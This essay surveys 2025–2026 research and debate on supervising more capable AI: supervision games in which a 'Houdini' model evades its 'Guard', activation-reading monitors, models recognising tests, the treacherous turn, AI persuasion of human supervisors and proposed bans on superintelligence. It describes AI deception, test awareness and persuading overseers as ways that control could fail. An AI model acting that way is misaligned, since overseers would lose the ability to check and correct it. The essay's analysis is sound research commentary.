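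A judge who guesses wins half the debates, so the figure for debate is hardly a success. All four estimates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. The games are simple, and the models played Houdini because their prompts told them to, so the results don't estimate how often real supervision would fail. Even so, the success rates are very far from the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention a US safety threshold for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

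Even a fairly low failure rate becomes serious when the risk is repeated. If each new generation of AI brought a 10 per cent chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control after seven generations would be less than half.

In this model supervision fails gradually. A Guard's chance of winning falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent over 800 points of game rating. This is partly because Engels and colleagues chose a smooth formula and fitted straight lines to the ratings, so a sudden failure beyond the models they tested would not appear in their forecasts. Supervisors would have four years to notice the decline if Houdinis gained 200 points a year on their Guards, but one year if they gained 800.

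The decline may differ between tasks. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so supervision improved when both sides became more capable. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini (the supervised model) more than the Guard (its supervisor). Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of supervision in which greater capability helps the supervisor more.

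### Reading a model's internal activity

A supervisor who can't judge a system's work might still find out how the system produced it. The simplest way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This written reasoning is becoming less informative because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

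Interpretability researchers instead study the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into words. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in ordinary text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The better the rebuilt numbers match the originals, the more information about the activation the text must contain.

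Anthropic used this method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the translations suggested that the model believed it was being tested, though it never wrote this. Supervisors need to know this before they rely on a clean test record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI investigators with the translations were better at working out what was wrong with the model than those without them.

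The method has an advantage when the capability gap is wide, because the translator starts as a copy of the system it describes and is therefore about as capable. But training rewards the translator only for text from which the other copy can rebuild the numbers. Training does not directly require the text to be true, or to mean the same thing to a human reader as to the other copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods, and supervisors of a more capable system would have to do the same.

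Two leading laboratories have given up full understanding as the main goal of their interpretability research. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, putting more emphasis on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

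### From the human range to systems beyond it

All these experiments relied on known correct answers. Burns and colleagues could calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) because they had the correct labels, and Carro and colleagues knew which statements were true. Nobody would have the correct answers for the work people would most want from a superintelligence, so supervisors might not know when their accuracy had fallen below 50 per cent.

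Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a method fails across a modest gap between two known models, as simple training on weak labels did for preferences, there is little reason to rely on it across a larger gap. A success doesn't show that the method will keep working as the gap grows. Researchers can extrapolate from their results, but they lack a good measure of how far they need to extrapolate. Chatbot Arena ratings, for example, come from human votes, so they can't separate two systems whose answers are both too good for voters to compare.

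Researchers can test supervision of superhuman systems in some narrow fields. In chess, they could have a novice choose between conflicting advice from two superhuman engines and count the wins. They could run a similar test in mathematics where a computer can check the proof. Such tests would show whether people can supervise superhuman systems when the outcome eventually becomes clear, but not whether they can do so when the outcome never becomes clear or is known only after the harm is done.

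Companies already face a smaller version of this problem each time they train a stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models that its current ones are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges a limitation, that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Supervisors can reduce that risk by increasing capability in small steps and checking their predictions against the results before each new step. This would reveal a gradual decline in supervision, provided that they can still judge whether the model's answers are correct and can still stop after a bad result.

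## 2025–2026: is AI a normal technology or a new kind of thing?

Engineers have made boilers, aircraft and medicines safer by moving in small steps and stopping after bad results. In 2025 two pairs of writers disagreed about whether this will work for AI. In April the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can control AI much as they control other technologies. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone will die.

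### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool, that its largest effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They present their view as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

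Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power, and then the powerful systems act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they work on the second, through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step instead. They accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely, but think people can decide how much power AI systems get.

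Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Like Kelly, they argue that intelligence has no single scale. They also object that the usual comparison is between a machine and a person without tools. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. AI is another such technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

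Chess is an awkward case for this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. The pair is as strong as the engine, but the person contributes only the authority to reject its moves. They expect few real tasks to be like this, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. So their charge of incoherence rests partly on a prediction about the limits of human ability, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong in one field after another.

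In a later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a self-driving car that rewrote its own software would still need a licence. Self-driving cars improved in a loop much like AlphaZero's, but over more than two decades instead of a few hours, because each round of learning needed more driving on real roads, and companies could expand that driving only as fast as safety allowed.

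However, they write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, which combines a fact with a recommendation. Cells in a laboratory dish grow at their own pace whatever anyone decides, but a rule that a person must approve every large payment lasts only as long as the company keeps it. Self-improvement can't abolish that rule directly, but if the AI has made no mistakes for a year and competitors have dropped their own rules, the company may decide the rule is a waste of money and drop it too.

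### Control without alignment

Discussions of control, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, concentrate too much on two extremes. One leaves safety to the AI's own values. The other has a person approve every action, which either turns that person into a rubber stamp or makes the product too slow to compete. Between these they list many methods that other industries already use:

- audits before release and at intervals afterwards
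- monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set limit
- "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires
- actions that people can reverse
- simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

They think alignment is useful but can't be the main defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or from a criminal who plans to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers work regardless of who requested the email. They would also give some protection against a misaligned AI that tried to steal passwords this way on its own initiative.

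Narayanan and Kapoor reject the paperclip maximiser scenario, in which an AI turns the world's resources into paperclips, because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" that ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips will fail long before anyone trusts it with a factory. This argument works well against machines that misunderstand orders, but less well against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine understands its orders and behaves well until it no longer needs to. They regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Better AI also helps to detect deception, they point out, and defenders can examine a system's internals, though the interpretability tools for this are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

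### The AI Futures Project replies

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and says most of its disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor follow from that.

The reply borrows a joke from a 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, to argue that superintelligence makes sense. Size has no single scale either. A snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This answers the objection about scales but not the one about tools, because humans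 might use AI to make themselves cleverer, and tree shrews could not use Mozart that way.

The reply accepts that some errors are irreducible but argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at human level. People from larger populations or with better methods tend to surpass each generation's greatest genius. Assuming a human-level limit is like having seen only runners and guessing that nothing can travel faster than 25 miles an hour.

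The two sides disagree most sharply about external limits on AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour, such as tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Institutions are cautious when mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions don't determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy AI that predicts sepsis, but a survey found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals.

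AI companies are the users that matter most to this argument. They can use a new model for AI research the day it is ready, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a company that uses its own model for research is doing both at once. OpenAI paused some of its training earlier this year, which suggests that it now treats development as a source of risk too.

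The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks control suits the early period, when AI is near human level. Ordinary computer security assumes that some parts of a system can certainly be trusted, that attackers have modest resources, and that the legal system will survive any attack. These assumptions may not hold against a hostile superintelligence. A good password stops most criminals but won't stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Organisations facing such enemies also try to ensure that their own agents are loyal, which corresponds to alignment.

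The comparison with spies supports both sides. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also apply the principle of least privilege, telling each officer only what the job requires, because vetting sometimes fails. The comparison doesn't show that a superintelligence would be an enemy. That claim needs a separate argument about its goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project replies that the supposedly less speculative risk of nuclear war is hardly better understood, since the middle half of forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050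 anywhere from 16 to 40 per cent. It adds that in early March 2020 some people thought a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China.

The asteroid is a helpful comparison because astronomers had seven years to measure it safely, which made it sensible to wait for better evidence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the decisive evidence about superintelligence, by contrast, will come only when it is too late to act on it.

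### Before and after

Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody chooses how they work inside. It claims that training them to succeed at hard tasks will make them pursue goals, but not necessarily the ones their makers had in mind, much as evolution selected people for passing on their genes and people still invented contraception. The book then follows Bostrom in arguing that a superintelligence with strange goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

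Yudkowsky and Soares explain more sharply than Bostrom why ordinary engineering would not help. Before an AI can overpower humanity, its makers can study it, make mistakes and try again, but after that point a mistake is final. Every method of control must therefore pass its tests before that point and work on the first attempt after it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but can't bring back for repairs.

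More careful testing can't close this gap. A test can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over without ceasing to be a test. A fake opportunity is informative only as long as the AI doesn't notice that it's fake, and Claude Opus 4.6 apparently recognized some of its tests as tests.

The gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is compatible with smooth progress, because a small difference in ability can greatly change what a system can do. One objection is that if capability rises gradually, the first dangerous system will be nearly identical to the last safe one, so whatever worked on one should work on the other. But consider a bank clerk who knows all but one digit of the combination to the vault and has never stolen from it. The manager can infer little from that clean record about what the clerk will do after learning the last digit. Similarly, the gap arises when an AI system crosses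 a threshold of power, because its earlier behavior is then weak evidence of what it will do.

Since the threshold is one of power, Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people can raise it by improving their defences. How capable an AI must be to overpower people depends on what it can reach, how well people have secured their laboratories and networks, and which other AI systems are helping them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence would get through any such defences, including by methods nobody has thought of. The two sides disagree about how far capability can substitute for access, and neither has measured this.

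Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint about the book. They say that readers would expect it to be full of evidence, but that it relies on vague theoretical arguments with long parables and analogies. They are not neutral, since critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of work that will destroy the world. A commenter who signs as S.K. answers them line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, and says that existing AI already looks alien. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit, and Grok 4 responded to a faulty instruction by playing a character called MechaHitler.

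S.K.'s examples are evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. They aren't evidence that the behaviour comes from lasting goals, or that a system would hide it, since millions of people could see both failures. Both also happened in the first of the book's two periods, when companies could still correct their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's central claim about the second period rests on argument, which is hard to avoid when nobody has built a superintelligence. But MIRI draws a very confident conclusion from such arguments. *The Problem* calls human extinction the "default outcome" unless governments halt development.

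### Can any evidence count against "AI is different"?

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous essay of June 2026, objects that any precedent can be dismissed by supposing that a future system will be different enough to break the comparison. When a sceptic points out that people have controlled other intelligent beings by coercion for thousands of years, the reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, which a superintelligence would not have. When the sceptic argues that AI can't be improving itself much, because no company has yet dismissed its programmers to buy more computing power, the reply is that a more capable system would get round whatever is holding AI back.

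The essay calls this premise self-sealing. Present systems can't refute it because it concerns a future system, which nobody has described precisely enough to rule anything out. This would explain why well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. The essay adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have full archives and know the outcome, so speculative predictions about an unprecedented machine should be less reliable still.

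The most effective reply came in a comment from Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent that admits to having a stake in the question. Luci argues that if people can't explain the past, it is just as hard to justify placing AI in the same class as earlier technologies. Someone who says AI will be like electricity is also making a prediction about an unprecedented machine. Luci concludes that wide uncertainty is reasonable, and that it favours caution when one possible outcome is much worse than the others. Another commenter suggests choosing between comparisons by mechanism, since it is fairly clear how AI might replace an accountant, but nobody could have said how television would.

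A simple rule of probability limits both sides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that today's control methods will fail on a superintelligence, and expects today's models to pass a certain test with 80 per cent probability. If failing the test would raise their estimate to 50 per cent, then passing it must lower the estimate to 25, because the two possible results have to average out to the starting figure:

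$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 25\% = 30\%$$

A person who treats every deceptive model as a warning must therefore treat every honest one as at least slightly reassuring. Likewise, someone who takes each safe release as proof that AI is normal must count each failure as some evidence against that view, not just as one more bug to fix.

"AI is different" is also too vague to test until someone names the difference. The experiments with weak judges and strong debaters could refute the claim that supervision breaks down at a certain capability gap. A claim about a new property can also be wrong, as the claim about learning without teachers was. The essay's criticism applies most strongly to the argument about the loss of evidence, whose supporters say in advance that no test on an earlier system will settle the matter. Even they can say what they would expect to see first, as Yudkowsky did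 when he expected some system to plot openly before learning to hide it.

### The Pinker–Alexander letters

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and they exchanged long open letters instead. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. He first argues that these scenarios depend on a view of intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

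Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument doesn't depend on anything so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass human intelligence. He expects progress to level off eventually, but knows of no good reason for it to do so just below human level. He reminds Pinker that they had a similar disagreement in an email discussion, which Aaronson (2022) describes in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Later models stopped making many of those blunders.

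Alexander also defends the idea of a general scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, the best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each. These patterns are good evidence that "more capable" is a meaningful description. They don't resolve Pinker's point about experiments, because a model that leads on every test may still have to wait for a clinical trial.

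Alexander is more worried than Pinker, but he argues that superintelligence differs in degree, as a point further along a trend he extends. Pinker denies that the trend measures a single thing. Fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on a difference in kind, so showing that AI is continuous with earlier technology would not answer it.

Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI appears to be aligned, cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points" and regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity as a safeguard,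 since people supply both. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. By this stage the two were arguing, like Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics, about whether people will keep control of what AI needs.

Two other contributions that autumn looked for the difference elsewhere. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, holds that AI systems are just computers. A mind, in his view, belongs to an organism with a single point of view, while one language model may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once. If Crane is right, AI and people differ in kind, but the difference has little bearing on control, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having a point of view. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the trouble lies in the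 eccentric way a few companies pursue AI, and that innovation could continue safely if they changed it. This is close to Drexler's position and faces the same difficulty, that customers may want the dangerous design.

### What a ban would cover

The two pictures of AI lead to conflicting policies. If superintelligence is the main danger, it is better for fewer organisations to be able to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation. They oppose it because it would concentrate AI in a few organisations, and they worry more about companies and governments misusing AI. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences and making AI widely available, including as open-source models that anyone can run. They admit that, if they are wrong, their approach could release an uncontrollable superintelligence. A few measures, such as making companies disclose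 more, help in either case.

How much the disagreement matters depends on what a precaution costs. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe, $L$ the loss it would cause, $r$ the share of the risk that a precaution removes and $c$ its cost. The precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

If a precaution halves the risk and costs a thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 0.2 per cent, as most people in this dispute do. If it costs a tenth, it is worthwhile only above 20 per cent, so Alexander might accept it but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would not. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because nobody has a sound way to estimate $p$. But the formula doesn't require a precise estimate when all plausible values of $p$ are on the same side of the threshold.

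The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, presents a ban on superintelligence as one that would sacrifice little because it would not restrict other AI. The statement welcomes AI tools and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio was among the first to sign, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

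The statement describes superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can confirm that a system meets this description until it exists, so an enforceable ban on building one has to use something that inspectors can measure beforehand. Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would forbid any training run of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

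| What the rule measures | Example | Why the line is hard to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better than all humans at nearly every cognitive task | Inspectors can confirm it only after someone has built the system |
| Computing power used in training | $10^{24}$ operations | Better methods achieve more with the same computing power |
| Chips | Eight of the best chips of 2024 | Small groups of chips are easy to hide, and newer chips do more |
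| Autonomy | Allow systems that answer questions, but not ones that act | A short program can turn the first sort into the second |

The MIRI limit is only about three times the computing power that trained GPT-3 in 2020, and the leading models of 2026 used far more. Its drafters don't believe that such models are superintelligent, but they set the limit low because they can't tell where the dangerous level is and want a wide margin. The ban would stop companies from training many ordinary successors to today's models, though it would leave existing models in use. Whether the precaution is worth that loss depends on probabilities that the two sides can't agree on.

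Even a low limit on training compute would become less effective over time. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ achieve today. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research to keep efficiency from rising further. Governments could instead lower the limit each year, but they would then have to ban training runs that had been legal the year before, on computers that many more people owned.

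A continuum from narrow AI to superintelligence doesn't by itself make a ban unworkable. Drink-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol although nothing special happens to a driver at that exact level. They work because police can measure alcohol easily, the measurement means the same from one year to the next, and a driver just over the limit is only slightly more dangerous than one just under it. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a given amount doesn't mean the same from one year to the next. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about before and after, superintelligence also fails the third condition, because the whole danger begins at a point nobody can locate in advance.

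The contrast between superintelligence and tools also combines two scales, capability and autonomy. A system like Bengio's Scientist AI might one day outperform every human at answering questions while having no goals of its own. It would be a superintelligence by capability but a tool by autonomy, so a treaty would have to say which standard counts. Inspectors could also miss Drexler's collection of services if they checked each one separately, because each could stay below any limit on training while together they did everything a superintelligence could do.

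## 2025–2026: forecasting, persuasion and mathematics at and beyond the human limit

The debate over whether AI is a normal technology is mostly about systems that nobody has built, but Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that people can test now. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

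Their reason is that chance plays a large part in both forecasting and persuasion. Even the best possible forecaster would make some errors, and they think "human performance is essentially near that limit". In chess, by contrast, people fall far short of what is possible because they calculate slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a superintelligence would have little advantage over people in two activities that bring power. But they don't settle how much small human weaknesses matter, so the advantage could be larger. Persuaders lose patience, and forecasters are often badly calibrated. For example, events they call 90 per cent likely might happen only 80 per cent of the time.

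### A tie with the best forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports these scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who is always certain and always right | 100 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
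| Ordinary language model | Just over 61 |
| Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything | 50 |

The scores fit the formula

$$\text{score} = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{B})$$

where $B$ is the average squared error. Someone who always answers 50 per cent is always out by 0.5, so $B$ is 0.25 and the score is 50.

Nobody could gain all of the 31 points that separate the superforecasters from a perfect score. If every event on the test really had a 90 per cent chance of happening, the best possible forecast would be 90 per cent, which would be off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the rest of the time. That would make $B$ 0.09 and the score 70, so superforecasters would already be almost at the limit. If the true chances were 99 per cent, the best possible forecaster would score 90, and superforecasters would be more than 20 points short. The scores can't distinguish these cases, because nobody observes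 the true chance of a one-off event. An AI that clearly beat the superforecasters would show that they were below the limit, but a tie would show very little about whether either had reached it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI drew level with superforecasters in May 2026 on questions that a computer generates from data such as share prices. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets, which more often need judgement about one-off events. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable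 over time.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, has a commercial reason to doubt the result. It argues in *Not So Fast* that if an AI's forecasts are tied to market prices, they will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also says that language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

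People and AI also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season. It has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third, a result Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls a statistical dead heat. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer contest on 20 August, with two people close behind. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and AFP reports that another AI came second.

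The win shows that the best AI forecasters rank with the best human ones. It is weak evidence that they have passed a human limit, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions and the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilful. Also, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

Metaculus tests teams in a separate series, which pits ten professional forecasters, called Pros, against the ten best bots. The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

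$$\text{score} = 100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the eventual outcome a 70 per cent chance of happening, the bots gave it about 57 per cent. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8 per cent. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94 per cent of the time. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished above every bot.

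If people are near the limit, one would expect roughly this result, with the bots improving quickly and then stopping at about the Pros' level. But Metaculus may also have measured the bots when they were still improving and about to overtake the Pros. The small improvement between spring and summer could easily be noise, so it doesn't show whether progress has slowed. The results so far haven't refuted the prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

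The claim that people are near the limit looks weaker in other fields. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared forecasts of company earnings by Samaya, an AI firm, with analysts' estimates. Samaya was closer 40 times out of 50. If the companies' results were independent, a forecaster only as good as the analysts would do this well less than once in 80,000 tries. They aren't quite independent, because a good quarter for the economy helps many firms at once. Analysts' estimates also tend to be slightly low, and an AI could gain just by correcting for that, but even then the forecasts of well-paid professionals evidently had room for improvement.

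Todd also found that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and counts this forecast as a failure. One of those problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. One miss at 5 per cent could be bad luck, but a better forecaster could have avoided repeated errors in the same direction.

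### Better than champions at changing minds

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

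If an AI can persuade people almost three times as well as canvassers can, the canvassers were probably not close to the limit of persuasion. But the study doesn't refute the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier experiment, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. A closer test would be whether an AI can persuade people to hand their savings to a fraudster, or persuade a guard to unlock a door, but researchers can't ethically run the savings test with real savings. Narayanan and Kapoor might also attribute part of the AI's advantage to patience, since a chatbot never gets tired. That would narrow the dispute about human limits, but a patient AI could still wear down a supervisor until they gave in.

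*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

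These results matter because most supervision of AI depends at some point on human judgement. A person rates an answer, approves a payment or decides whether to restart a system after an alarm, and these methods are reliable only if the system can't persuade that person to make the wrong decision. Bostrom's boxed AI could escape by persuading someone who read its messages. The result for covert persuasion is mildly reassuring about supervisors who work beside an AI every day and might absorb its opinions without noticing. The result for open argument is more worrying, because a supervisor making an important decision will probably ask the system to explain itself.

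Adding supervisors may not help, because once each is right less than half the time, a majority vote is even less likely to be right than a single supervisor. Suppose 101 independent supervisors would each judge a plan correctly 60 per cent of the time. Their majority would be right about 98 times in 100. If the AI argues for the wrong answer and lowers each supervisor's accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 39 per cent, the majority will be right about once in 100. This example illustrates the danger but doesn't estimate its size, since a trained inspector's verdict is probably harder to shift than an opinion about economic policy.

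A persuasive AI isn't always harmful, because it may be arguing for the truth. But people recognise a good argument partly by finding it convincing, and a skilled persuader can make a bad one convincing too. Debate between two AI systems is meant to counter this by giving the other side an equally skilled speaker. Supervisors can also judge written work without talking to the system that produced it, or leave the checking to software that no argument can sway, as mathematicians already can with formal proof checkers.

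### Proofs that had escaped people

AI overtook the best mathematicians within months. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems new to the models, and that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. By the end of November, AI had settled two major questions in the theory of computing that those mathematicians had left open.

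One of them concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Imagine $n$ switches and a list of demands, each of which names three switch settings and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every demand, or to establish that none exists. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts, which for 50 switches is about a million billion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that cleverer methods could help only so much, because for some fixed number $c$ greater than zero, the time $T(n)$ needed in the worst case would always be at least

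$$T(n) \ge 2^{cn}$$

OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. The AI had found a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, so for any $c > 0$, the method takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. Anthropic also posted a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments have lost their support.

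Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Nobody had found the method before, but once it existed, experts could follow it well enough to improve the explanation. This is encouraging for anyone who has to check the work of a more capable system.

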